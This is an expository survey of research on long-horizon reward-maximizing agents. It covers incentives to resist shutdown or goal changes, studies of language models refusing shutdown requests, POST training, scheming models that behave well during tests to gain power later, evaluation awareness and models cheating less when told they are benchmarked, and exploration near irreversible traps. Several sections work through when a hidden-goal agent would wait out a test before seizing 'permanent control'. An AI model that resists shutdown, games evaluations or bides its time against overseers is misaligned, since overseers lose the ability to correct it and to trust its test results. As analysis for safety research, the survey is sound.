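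Tests of current language models suggest that training can produce unusual preferences about shutdown. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of partly completed programming and command-line tasks and gave the models a tool for verifying the requests. In 63,000 tests of seven models, the non-compliance rates were 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% in three settings. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model in a single setting, at 11.7%. Without the tool, its rate in that setting was 47.5%.

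Some models refused to stop even after verifying a request, often to finish the task. But none of these models is known to maximize a long-run average, and stopping a programming task is a much smaller loss than losing reward permanently. The low rates are therefore better evidence against treating trained systems as random draws than about how a limit-average agent would behave.

### Patience and the cost of resisting shutdown

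Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) derives conclusions about shutdown from an agent's preferences rather than from counts of reward functions. People can press a button to shut the agent down, and the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent them from pressing it, or try to make them press it.

Thornley's First Theorem shows that an agent will try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the button to stay unpressed, and will try to get it pressed if it prefers shutdown. The main conditions are that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, prefers higher chances of better outcomes, and does not mind tampering with the button in itself.

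The Second Theorem shows that such preferences are hard to avoid. Suppose an agent can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and it prefers more facts when the lengths are equal. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. Suppose also that the agent's preferences are transitive, independent of which other options are available, and complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Then it can be indifferent between the two lives in at most 6 of the 36 pairs.

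The Third Theorem concerns the price an agent will pay to influence the button. It keeps those conditions and adds that the agent is indifferent between two lives if they have the same reward at every step and the same time of shutdown. It also assumes some patience: the agent would accept a loss at an earlier step for a large enough gain later, and would reject an equally large early gain if the later loss were large enough. The proof compares a life that continues with the same life cut short by shutdown:

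1. Suppose the agent likes the continued life at least as much as shutdown. By patience, it likes a version with an early loss and a larger later gain even more. It therefore prefers taking the early loss and continuing to being shut down.
2. Suppose instead that it prefers shutdown to the continued life. It also prefers the continued life to a version with an early gain and a larger later loss. It therefore gives up the early gain in order to be shut down.

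For example, Thornley considers an agent that would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. It would give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. A perfectly patient agent would give up as many as 100. Thornley concludes that there is a trade-off, since patience makes agents more useful but also more willing to make sacrifices to influence shutdown.

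With an endless future and no discounting, there is no upper limit on the reward an agent would give up to avoid shutdown. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 per step while it runs and 0 after it is shut down. With γ = 0.99, continuing forever has a value of 100, so the agent would give up at most 100 now to prevent an immediate shutdown. An overtaking agent would give up a billion, because it would recover the loss after a billion steps. A limit-average agent would also give up a billion, because it gives the loss zero weight.

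The same is true if resistance is unlikely to succeed. Suppose an agent can lower the chance of permanent shutdown by one in a million by giving up 1,000 units of reward once. This raises its expected limit average by 0.000001, so a limit-average agent does it. An overtaking agent does too, although its expected total takes a billion steps to recover. An agent with γ = 0.99 does not, because the reduction is worth only 0.0001 to it.

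Thornley asks whether people can ensure that tampering with the button always loses an agent more reward than it is willing to give up. No finite total loss is large enough to deter an undiscounted agent in this position, but a permanent loss at every step can be. If the agent had to give up 0.1 reward per step forever to guard its button, it would do so only if this lowered its chance of shutdown by more than about 10 percentage points.

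This indifference also affects a proposal to train agents to dislike tampering. Thornley doubts that developers could make such an aversion general and strong enough. If the aversion is a one-time penalty, a limit-average agent ignores it.

Thorstad objects that Thornley's theorem leaves out the effect of a request. A dog may prefer to keep what it has found but still drop it when told to. Similarly, an agent that cares about people's wishes may prefer to continue in general but prefer to stop when asked. A request is also evidence that continuing could be harmful. For a limit-average agent, these considerations matter only if they affect its long-run reward, for example because ignoring the request would cause lasting harm that its objective penalizes.

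An agent can also have an incentive to seek shutdown. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes such an agent, whose rewards are negative everywhere except in the shutdown state, where the reward is zero. If it maximizes the limit average and staying active would keep that average below zero, it will accept any finite loss to be shut down.

### Pauses and permanent shutdown

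Turner et al. and Thornley model shutdown as final, but overseers may only want to pause an agent for inspection or repairs. If the agent is certain to resume with the same goals and opportunities, the pause is only a finite delay, so it doesn't change the agent's limit-average reward.

An overtaking agent does count the lost reward. If it normally gets 1 per step, it loses 1,000 during a pause of 1,000 steps, and it would give up any smaller amount to avoid the pause. The following table shows how much reward each agent would give up now to prevent various interruptions, assuming a reward of 1 per step while the agent runs and 0 while it is stopped.

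| Interruption | Limit average | Overtaking | Discounting, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1,000-step pause, starting now | Indifferent | Up to 1,000 | Up to about 100 |
| Permanent shutdown now instead of 1,000 steps later | Indifferent | Up to 1,000 | Up to about 100 |
| A 0.1% chance of permanent shutdown now | Any finite amount | Any finite amount | Up to 0.1 |
| A pause on every tenth step forever | Any finite amount | Any finite amount | About 10 |
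| A change of goals that costs 0.1 per step forever | Any finite amount | Any finite amount | Up to 10 |

If permanent shutdown is certain to come eventually, a limit-average agent has no reason to postpone it, even by a million years. But it would accept any finite loss of reward for a small chance of avoiding shutdown forever. An agent that is indifferent to a pause might still resist it, since the reward lost by resisting also has zero weight.

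As with a stretch of misconduct, a pause that is certain to end does not change the agent's limit average, however long the pause is expected to last. But suppose that, while the agent is off, overseers restart it with probability 1/2 on the first day, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third, and so on. The chance that the agent never restarts is then about 29%, and its expected limit average falls from 1 to about 0.71.

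In practice, an agent can rarely be certain that a pause will end. Its overseers might lose funding, decide to replace it or find a reason during the inspection to shut it down for good. Even if the chance of permanent shutdown is small, the agent has a reason to give up any finite amount of reward to reduce it. It therefore has a reason to resist the pause if resisting lowers that chance, and to comply if resisting raises it. An agent that faces a 0.1% risk of permanent shutdown if it accepts the pause and a 1% risk if it resists will accept.

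Overseers might also change the agent's goals during the pause. The agent judges this change by its present goals. If the modified agent would get 0.9 per step by that standard instead of 1, the loss of 0.1 per step would be permanent, and the original agent would accept any finite loss of reward to prevent it. It would also accept any finite loss in exchange for a repair that permanently raised its reward per step from 1 to 1.001.

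### Agents without a preference for longer lives

The remedy Thornley (2025) proposes in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* is to give up completeness by training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in an agent's life. The agent may prefer a life with five discoveries to one with four if both last equally long, but it has no preference between lives of different lengths. The aim is for the agent never to give up anything to change how long it runs.

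*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) tests a training method for this in small grid worlds. The agent moves around a grid collecting coins until the round ends, and it can press a button to delay the end. It plays a series of 64 rounds and cannot tell them apart. The method reduces the agent's reward in a round if the agent has chosen the same round length too often in the series.

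The method multiplies the reward by 0.9 raised to the power N − (i − 1)/k, where i is the number of the current round, k is the number of possible lengths, and N is how often the agent has already chosen this length. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent chose the longer one in each of the first ten rounds. In round 11, the method multiplies its reward by about 0.59 if it chooses the longer length again and by about 1.69 if it chooses the shorter one. The best policy is to choose both lengths equally often and collect as many coins as possible in the time available.

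In the main experiment, a round lasts 4 steps, or 8 if the agent presses the button. Thornley and colleagues scored neutrality from 0, for an agent that always chooses the same length, to 1, for an agent that chooses each length equally often. Agents trained with the new method averaged 0.995. Those trained with ordinary rewards almost always pressed the button and averaged 0.199. Usefulness, the share of available coins that an agent collects for its chosen length, was 0.900 with the new method and 0.936 with ordinary rewards. Both groups learned at about the same speed.

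In another test, one coin was worth between a hundredth and a hundred times as much as the other. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when the values differed by at most a factor of ten. A score of 0.5 means choosing one length about 89% of the time.

Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent that chooses at random how long a game lasts will probably also accept shutdown, which is a separate behavior. They reason that it would be odd to settle a choice by tossing a coin and then give something up to bias the coin. They call the full argument somewhat speculative.

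Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They also gave the models a new kind of task, in which the models could pay to influence when shutdown occurred. According to a summary of the work with the same title, the training roughly halved the average probability that the models did so. For Qwen it fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's dropped to 0.23 after starting at 0.42.

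Thorstad's main criticism is that neutrality can make an agent give up large gains. Even if a longer life would let it collect a thousand times as many coins, a neutral agent still chooses the shorter one half the time. The usefulness score does not reflect this loss because it compares each life only with others of the same length. Thornley and colleagues accept the loss because agents that prefer longer lives might resist shutdown.

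POST allows an agent to have preferences between lives of the same length, and two endless lives have the same length even if overseers change the agent's goals in one of them. An agent with endless objectives could therefore be neutral about shutdown and still accept any finite loss to keep its goals.

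## What good behavior during a finite test can show

Overseers cannot read an agent's objective directly, so they usually infer it from the agent's behavior in tests. Every test ends after some number of steps, N. If the agent maximizes its limit-average reward, those steps have no weight in its objective, which limits what overseers can learn from them.

### Any finite conduct fits any long-run objective

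A communicating environment is one in which the agent can get from every state to every other state, so no mistake is permanent. Take such an environment with finitely many states and actions, any reward function, and any conduct during the first N steps. Some policy begins with exactly that conduct and still achieves the highest possible limit average. The proof has three steps:

1. The best limit average the agent can achieve is the same from every state. From a state s, the agent can travel to any other state t and then follow the best policy from there. The journey is certain to end, so it has zero weight, and s is at least as good a starting point as t. The same argument with s and t swapped shows that they are equally good.
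2. After N steps the agent is in some state, whatever it has done so far. From there it can follow a policy that achieves this best limit average.
3. The first N steps have zero weight too, so the whole policy, including its first N steps, is optimal.

This works for every reward function, so overseers who assume only that the agent is optimal cannot rule out any limit-average objective from N steps of observation.

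For example, suppose a robot is in one of two rooms, a workshop or a vault, and on each step it can stay or switch rooms. Its overseers want it in the workshop, but they don't know whether its objective gives a reward of 1 for each step in the workshop or for each step in the vault. They watch it stay in the workshop for 1,000 steps. It could have the workshop objective and stay there forever. But it could also have the vault objective, because it can still move to the vault for good and get a limit average of 1, the highest possible. A test of a billion steps would be no more conclusive. Similarly, 1,000 steps in the vault would not rule out the workshop objective.

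The robot with the vault objective has to change its behavior after the test. It cannot do this with a stationary policy if the workshop looks the same as before. If the overseers knew that the robot followed a deterministic stationary policy, a single decision to stay in the workshop would rule out the vault objective. But an agent that has a memory or can see the date may respond differently to the same room later.

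A test can also rule out objectives if the agent's choices have permanent consequences. Suppose an agent accepts a permanent shutdown it could have avoided. If the agent is optimal and understands the situation, its objective cannot rank shutdown below the best available alternative. Ordinary good behavior rarely has such permanent consequences, so it leaves most objectives possible even when the environment is not communicating.

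### What early choices reveal under other criteria

In the robot example, an overtaking agent's first decision to stay in the workshop rules out the vault objective. With that objective, the agent would lose 1 for every step it spent in the workshop, and it could never make up the loss, because the vault's reward is the same whenever the agent arrives.

This changes if misbehaving during the test has permanent consequences. Suppose a robot that enters the vault during the test gets 10 steps of reward before its overseers shut it down for good, but nobody stops it if it waits until the test is over. Entering at once brings a total of 10, while waiting brings nothing during the N-step test and then 1 per step forever, so waiting has the higher running total after step N + 10. An overtaking robot with the vault objective therefore waits, however long the test is. A limit-average robot now has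 a reason to wait too, because its limit average is 1 if it waits and 0 if it does not.

A discounting robot waits only if the delayed reward is worth more than the 10 steps it could have immediately. If it knows how long the test will last, the condition is

γᴺ > 1 − γ¹⁰.

| Discount factor | Longest test the robot waits out |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 steps |
| 0.99 | 233 steps |
| 0.999 | 4,607 steps |
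| 0.9999 | 69,078 steps |
| No discounting (limit average or overtaking) | Any finite number |

At γ = 0.99, a robot with the vault objective passes a test of 200 steps but goes straight to the vault if the test lasts 300. A long enough test would therefore expose any discounting robot of this kind, but no finite test would expose an undiscounted one. To judge how long a discounting robot's test must be, the overseers would need some idea of its discount factor and of how much it could gain.

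### Goals that extend beyond training

An AI model with a harmful long-run aim might behave well for as long as anyone is checking. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls models "schemers" if they perform well in training to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs. Power is useful for many goals, so if performing well helps a model gain power, many different goals could lead to the same good behavior. Carlsmith estimated about a 25% chance of substantial scheming in a model that is somewhat better than human-level, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and was trained with standard methods on varied, long tasks.

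Carlsmith defines an episode as the period over which training directly pressures a model to optimize the consequences of its actions. A schemer needs a goal that extends beyond the episode, since later power would otherwise be of no use to it, and far enough to include the time when it could use that power. If an episode lasts a day and a model's goal covers only the coming week, the model has little reason to scheme when its first chance of escaping its developers' control is a year away. Similarly, Carlsmith argues that if a model is curious only within the episode, slightly extending its curiosity may not lead to scheming if developers can still modify the model throughout the longer period.

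A limit-average objective extends past every episode and every possible payoff date. One of Carlsmith's reasons for comfort is that the power a model might eventually gain may not justify what it gives up by performing well in training. That reason doesn't apply to a limit-average agent, because a finite period of training has no effect on its long-run average. But the payoff has to last indefinitely, so controlling the world for a million years and then returning to the earlier state of affairs would be worth nothing to it.

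Training can discourage goals that extend beyond the episode, at least early on. Carlsmith imagines a model that learns to collect gold coins over all time when its developers only want coins within the episode. The developers can offer it fewer coins during the episode in return for more afterwards, and train it against accepting. This works best before the model understands that it is in training. Once it does, it might turn down the offer to protect its goal, and the developers would see the behavior they wanted.

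Lengthening training episodes does not solve this problem. Carlsmith points out that a month is still very different from a trillion years, and that no training process on Earth can directly penalize a model for ignoring what happens in the year five trillion. He suspects that training on longer episodes makes goals beyond the episode somewhat more likely, because the model gets used to reasoning about distant consequences. Developers also can't directly train a limit-average objective, because they see only finitely many rewards and so can't directly reward a high limit average or penalize a low one. A model could acquire such an objective only through how it generalized.

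### Why the agent might behave well, or fail to wait

The proof shows that a harmful limit-average agent can behave well during a test, but not that it will. In a communicating environment, the agent is indifferent between good and bad behavior during the test, so to predict what it will do, overseers need to know how it chooses between options it values equally.

How much testers can learn from a pass depends heavily on how harmful agents behave during the test. Suppose that 10% of the agents that might be tested have a harmful limit-average objective, that the rest always behave well, and that the test offers ten chances to misbehave. If harmful agents decide each time by tossing a fair coin, each has a one in 1,024 chance of passing. After a pass, the probability that the agent is harmful falls from 10% to about one in 9,200. But if every harmful agent behaves well throughout, perhaps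 because failing would mean permanent shutdown, the probability stays at 10%. A pass doesn't rule out a harmful objective in either case, but in the first it is strong evidence against one.

Training may well lead an indifferent agent to behave well, because it reinforces whatever earns reward on the episode. This habit could continue after the test, and the objective would give the agent no reason to drop it as long as nothing permanent was at stake. The test would then be a fair guide to the agent's ordinary conduct, but a poor guide to what it would do if breaking the habit could gain it a lasting advantage.

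Waiting can also be risky, even for an agent that doesn't mind the delay itself. Other AI systems might gain ground in the meantime, or developers might change the agent's goals. Carlsmith notes that training may keep changing a model's goals even while the model performs well to protect them. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of gaining permanent control if it acts now and a 90% chance if it acts after the test, but on every step there is a 0.1% chance that it loses the opportunity for good. If it waits N steps, its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.999ᴺ, which is above 50% only if N is at most 587, so a longer test would lead the agent to act early. The risk has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.999.

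If there is no such risk and waiting keeps improving the agent's chances, it may wait forever and behave well the whole time, as in the puzzle of free delays.

Developers can make waiting and planning harder. Carlsmith suggests putting models under time pressure, making them rely on human-readable written reasoning, and making real opportunities to escape difficult to tell apart from traps. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) proposes making real use resemble a safety test. The proposal targets an AI that behaves as if it were in a test until it is sure that it is not. Such an AI only needs to recognize real use. This policy does not reduce a limit-average agent's long-run reward if the agent will certainly become sure eventually, but the agent gains nothing by it if the doubt never ends.

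All of this assumes an agent whose objective is a limit average, and nobody has shown that any current AI model has one.

### How current models respond to tests

Researchers have more evidence on a different question, whether models can tell that they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) calls this ability evaluation awareness and warns that test results lose validity if models behave differently in tests than in real use.

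The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the model considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This is not evidence of undiscounted goals, because a model that cared only about the next few minutes could recognize a test just as well.

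A model may also recognize a test without changing its behavior. In its audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for cases in which the model's internal workings linked the belief that it was in a test to a specific choice. It found such a link in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little indication of how much the behavior changed or in which direction.

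In a quick test reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to the prompt telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behavior. With that line added, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

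Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose shifted its success rate substantially, with correct and incorrect purposes having opposite effects. The line that peralice added also mentions what the benchmark measures, which may explain why the line had such a large effect.

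Hsu and Arnesen also found that all six models they studied did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use. One would expect the opposite from agents that behave well only during tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the purpose of the test. These results do not rule out agents that wait for a rare opportunity, because ordinary use may not contain one.

Neither good nor bad behavior in a test rules out a limit-average objective, but bad behavior is usually more informative. A harmful agent may have a reason to imitate a harmless one, while a harmless agent seldom has a reason to imitate a harmful one. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) recommends that evaluators count bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even if the model believed that nothing around it was real. It examines a security incident during AISI's own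 testing in July 2026, in which the model wrongly stated that its targets were simulated, and finds that models make such statements even when the evidence available to them does not support them.

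## Mistakes that cannot be undone and guarantees that hold only in the limit

In a communicating environment, an agent can recover from anything it does, so it can behave in any way during a finite test and still achieve the best possible limit average. Many real environments are not communicating. Yu and Heidt describe a robot that goes down a slope too steep to climb back up and another that damages its parts beyond repair on a risky route. They call such environments multichain, meaning an agent can settle permanently into different regions, some worse than others.

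A finite stretch of behavior has zero weight only if the agent can still reach the same infinite reward sequences afterwards. Let g\*(s) be the highest limit average the agent can achieve from state s. In a communicating environment, g\* is the same in every state. In other environments, a mistake that takes the agent from s to s′, even in a single step, can lower its highest achievable limit average from g\*(s) to g\*(s′). Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 per step on open ground and 0.2 per step at the bottom of a pit it cannot leave. The pit is a trap, and a single fall lowers the robot's reward by 0.8 per step forever.

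A limit-average agent that knows where the pit is will take a detour of any finite length to avoid it, just as it would accept any finite loss to avoid permanent shutdown. But an agent in an unfamiliar environment doesn't know where the traps are.

### Exploring among traps

Such an agent usually learns by trying actions whose results it cannot predict. If each of these exploratory steps has an independent 0.1% chance of leading into a trap, the chance of avoiding a trap for n steps is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 37% for 1,000 steps.

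If the agent gets 1 per step outside the trap and 0 inside it, those 1,000 steps lower its expected limit average from 1 to 0.37. The agent should take the 1,000 risky steps only if they would reveal a way to get more than about 2.72 per step forever. If there were no traps, any permanent improvement would justify the 1,000 steps.

Exploring less and less often does not remove the danger, as the following table shows.

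| When the agent explores | Exploratory steps in the first million | Chance of avoiding the trap for a million steps | Chance of avoiding it forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every tenth step | 100,000 | Almost 0 | 0 |
| Perfect-square steps (1, 4, 9, …) | 1,000 | 37% | 0 |
| Steps 1, 2, 4, 8, … | 20 | 98% | 0 |
| The first 1,000 steps only | 1,000 | 37% | 37% |

If every mistake were reversible, exploring at the perfect-square steps would have zero weight in the long-run reward, because those steps have density zero. With traps, an agent that follows the same schedule is certain to fall into one eventually. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), which concerns robots that learn without anyone resetting them, gives a general formula in which the chance of avoiding irreversible states is the product of the chances of avoiding them at each step. This product goes to zero if the risk per step never falls below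 some fixed positive level. An agent has a positive chance of staying safe forever only if its risks at all steps add up to a finite total.

A cleverer learning method cannot solve this problem by itself. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an environment in which an agent gets a reward of 1 per step as long as it takes action *a*, but gets 0 forever once it takes action *b*. In a second environment, the two actions are exchanged. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't tell which action is the trap when it first acts. If it chooses *b* with probability p, it enters the trap with probability p in the first environment and 1 − p in the second, so the risk is at least 50% in at least one of them. In that environment, its expected loss grows in proportion to time.

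Researchers usually avoid the problem by assuming there are no traps, or that someone resets the agent after each round. Kosoy points out that learning methods that are designed for such conditions and work in a wide enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

### A trapped agent can count as optimal

An objective that gives finite stretches zero weight is different from a guarantee that covers only the limit. The objective determines what the agent tries to achieve, while the guarantee is a theorem about how well a learning method works. The theorem may not cover any finite period, even if the agent discounts future reward and so cares mostly about the near future.

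*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two guarantees of this kind. Let h be everything that has happened to the agent so far. Let V\*(h) be the highest discounted value any policy could achieve from that point on, and V(h) the value of the agent's own policy, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

- An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap V\*(h) − V(h) approaches zero as time passes, in every environment of a given class.
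- It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over the first T steps approaches zero as T grows.

Suppose one lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 and another does so with probability 1/3. Strong optimality requires the agent's chance of choosing the better lever to approach 1. Weak optimality requires only that the share of steps on which it chooses that lever approach 1, so the agent can make infinitely many mistakes if they become rare enough.

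Both definitions compare the agent only with what is possible from its present position. An agent in a trap where every action gives 0 has a gap of zero, because V\*(h) and V(h) are both 0. An agent that has avoided the trap and achieves 0.95 out of a possible 1 has a gap of 0.05, so it does worse by this measure. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent would count as optimal even if it deliberately entered an inescapable "hell". They consider this an unavoidable consequence of learning in environments with irreversible mistakes.

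A limit-average agent has every reason to avoid a trap, but the guarantee gives an agent no credit for doing so.

Guarantees that hold only in the limit are still standard in this field. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, prove that their agent's gap from optimal performance eventually stays below any chosen small margin, given suitable settings and assumptions. The agent acts at random at a constant rate. If that rate is 1% and there are ten possible actions, it takes each action at least 0.1% of the time. The guarantee still holds if one of the ten is always fatal, even though the agent then has at most a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and is certain to die eventually.

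### Why asymptotic optimality forces an agent to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that the danger comes from the guarantee itself. If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every environment a computer could simulate, including random ones, then any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. Applied to the agent's own destruction, this means the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", their term for being unable to destroy itself.

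The theorem assumes "No Heaven", meaning that no course of action in the true environment gives the agent a value that approaches the maximum of 1. An agent that received nearly maximal reward forever could safely stop exploring because it would have almost nothing to gain.

One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested this, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. The proof follows the same line of thought:

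1. Take any plan that the agent keeps having the chance to carry out, such as jumping off a roof, and suppose it does so only n − 1 times.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one until the agent has jumped n times, after which it gives the maximum reward forever. Since the agent never makes the nth jump, its experience is the same in both.
3. In the second environment, the agent keeps passing up a value of 1. By the No Heaven assumption, its actual value stays below 1 by some margin, so the gap does not approach zero and the agent is not asymptotically optimal there.
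4. The guarantee covers the second environment too, so the agent must make the nth jump. This is true for every n, so it jumps infinitely often.
5. If each jump has at least some fixed chance ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n jumps is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero.

Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for weakly optimal agents, about opportunities that recur at a steady rate. The asymptotically optimal agents that researchers had designed by then explore enough to end up the same way even without the No Heaven assumption.

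"Incapacitated" is a strong word for what the theorem establishes. It means that, after some time, the agent no longer has recurring, recognizable opportunities to destroy itself with some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues argue that this would be a huge loss of capacity for an advanced agent in the real world, since even a pen gives a person a way to harm themselves. But an extremely well-protected agent would also meet the definition. The theorem also gives no time limit, and an agent that explores rarely could survive for a very long time.

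The result depends on the requirement that the agent eventually do well in every computable environment, however far-fetched. The agents in the theorem discount their rewards, so their objective still counts the near future. An agent that simply maximizes its expected discounted reward, without having to meet this requirement, may sensibly stop exploring.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has a discount factor of 0.9. One action always pays 1/2. Another pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it will never pay. Trying it once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it never pays rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent gives up and never finds out if the action starts to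 pay later.

AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent that considers every computable environment, can stop exploring in the same way, so it is not asymptotically optimal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration can fix this, for example through Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts on it for a while. But Cohen and colleagues expect the Thompson sampling agent, among others, to be destroyed or incapacitated.

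### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that lets a mentor explore for it. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next action. When it doesn't defer, it does what it currently believes is best. Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of deferring goes to zero. In the limit, its policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's and may be worth more.

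They tested Mentee in a simulated 10 × 10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. An agent that entered a trap received −30 on every step from then on. Each cell contained a trap with probability 0.2. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. All the learning agents used a discount factor of 0.99 and planned six steps ahead.

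Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee outperformed its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps. The comparison between agents depends mostly on the size of a trap's penalty. If an agent falls into a trap in one of the 20 runs, its average reward per step eventually drops by about 1.5, which is more than a dispenser ever gives. The experiment therefore shows mainly that a mentor who knows where the traps are can keep a learner out of them.

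Mentee's guarantee still holds only in the limit, and it compares Mentee's performance with what the mentor's would be from Mentee's current position. Cohen and colleagues say that Mentee explores safely but could still destroy itself while doing what it wrongly believes is best.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove a safety guarantee that covers an agent's whole lifetime. Their agent considers its most probable models of the world, enough to cover, say, 95% of its beliefs, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. It defers to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better. By making the agent pessimistic enough, its designers can bring the probability that it ever causes an unprecedented event of a given class as close to zero as they like. They do not have to specify which event in the class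 worries them. But the mentor might still cause such an event, and running the agent exactly would require an impractical amount of computation.

### Bounding the total loss

The essay *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* asks whether researchers can aim for anything stronger than safety in the limit. It considers an agent that correctly learns people's values from its observations. Some finite sequence of observations would presumably convince even this agent that everyone would be better off dead. Cosmic rays have a tiny but positive chance of flipping exactly the bits in its memory that produce this sequence, so nobody can say that the agent will be safe for its entire lifetime with probability 1. In the long run, however, such errors make up only a small and steady share of its data, and a competent learner should be able to allow for them.

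This argument rules out eliminating the risk, but not making it very low. One commenter suggested looking for a bound on the probability that the agent is still performing badly after a given time. Kosoy replied that delegative reinforcement learning is "safe not just asymptotically".

In this approach, the agent can delegate any decision to an advisor. Kosoy assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and that in every state it has at least a small probability of taking an action that is best in the long run. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, and drops any whose probability falls below a threshold. At regular intervals it picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list.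 If so, the action is safe, since the advisor avoids traps. Otherwise, the agent delegates the decision.

Kosoy measures the agent's loss against a policy that is optimal from the start, so falling into a trap counts in full. As a share of the highest possible value, the loss is at most a constant times (1 − γ)^(1/4), so halving the bound requires a horizon 16 times as long. The constant depends on factors such as the number of hypotheses. If it were 1, an agent with an effective horizon of 10,000 steps would lose at most 10% of the possible value and delegate on the order of 10 times. With a horizon of 100 million steps, it would lose at most 1% and delegate on the order of 100 times.

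If an agent had a 5% chance of falling into an early trap and losing everything, its expected loss would be at least 5%, so a bound below 5% rules this out. But the guarantee depends on assumptions about the advisor that Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, calls unrealistic for humans in the real world. These assumptions also make the method unsuitable for an AI meant to prevent catastrophes, because they require an advisor who can already avoid every catastrophe. In the later discussion, Kosoy describes a version that allows the advisor a small chance of causing permanent harm.

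### Recognizing unfamiliar situations

Kosoy's result requires a finite number of states, but in the real world an agent rarely sees exactly the same situation twice. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) allows infinitely many states and assumes that what is safe in one state is probably safe in similar ones. The agent asks a mentor for help whenever its current state is too far from those in which it has already received relevant advice.

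Plaut and colleagues compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that falls into a trap cannot count as successful. Both the average loss per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help go to zero as the planned number of steps, T, grows. However, the bound on the average loss shrinks only like T to the power −1/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about 4 million times as many with ten. They say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it must measure perfectly how similar two states are.

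In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that has no mentor. On each step, the agent can either abstain and get a reward of 0, or act and get a reward that is at most 1 but may be arbitrarily negative. A mistake in this setting is irreparable because the loss is so large, not because the agent gets stuck.

The zero weight of finite stretches also depends on rewards staying within fixed bounds. Suppose an agent's first action reduces its reward by 2 with probability 1/2, by 4 with probability 1/4, by 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Every possible loss is finite and disappears from the long-run average. But the expected loss is infinite, so the expected average reward over the first T steps is minus infinity for every T. Liaw and Plaut prove that any method that always acts on the first step can have an infinite expected loss.

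Their own method acts only in situations close enough to familiar ones, and only while the evidence doesn't show that acting is harmful. If the situations come from a fixed probability distribution, the method's average loss per step goes to zero as the planned number of steps grows. But caution doesn't help if every situation is far from anything familiar, because the agent can't safely find out whether acting would be beneficial and learns nothing about this by abstaining.

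## Agents with finite horizons or high discount factors

Real agents have finite lives, because machines wear out, projects end and developers replace old models. A finite stretch of behavior therefore has some weight, so results about endless streams of reward may not apply exactly. But that weight may be very small if the stretch is short compared with the rest of the agent's life.

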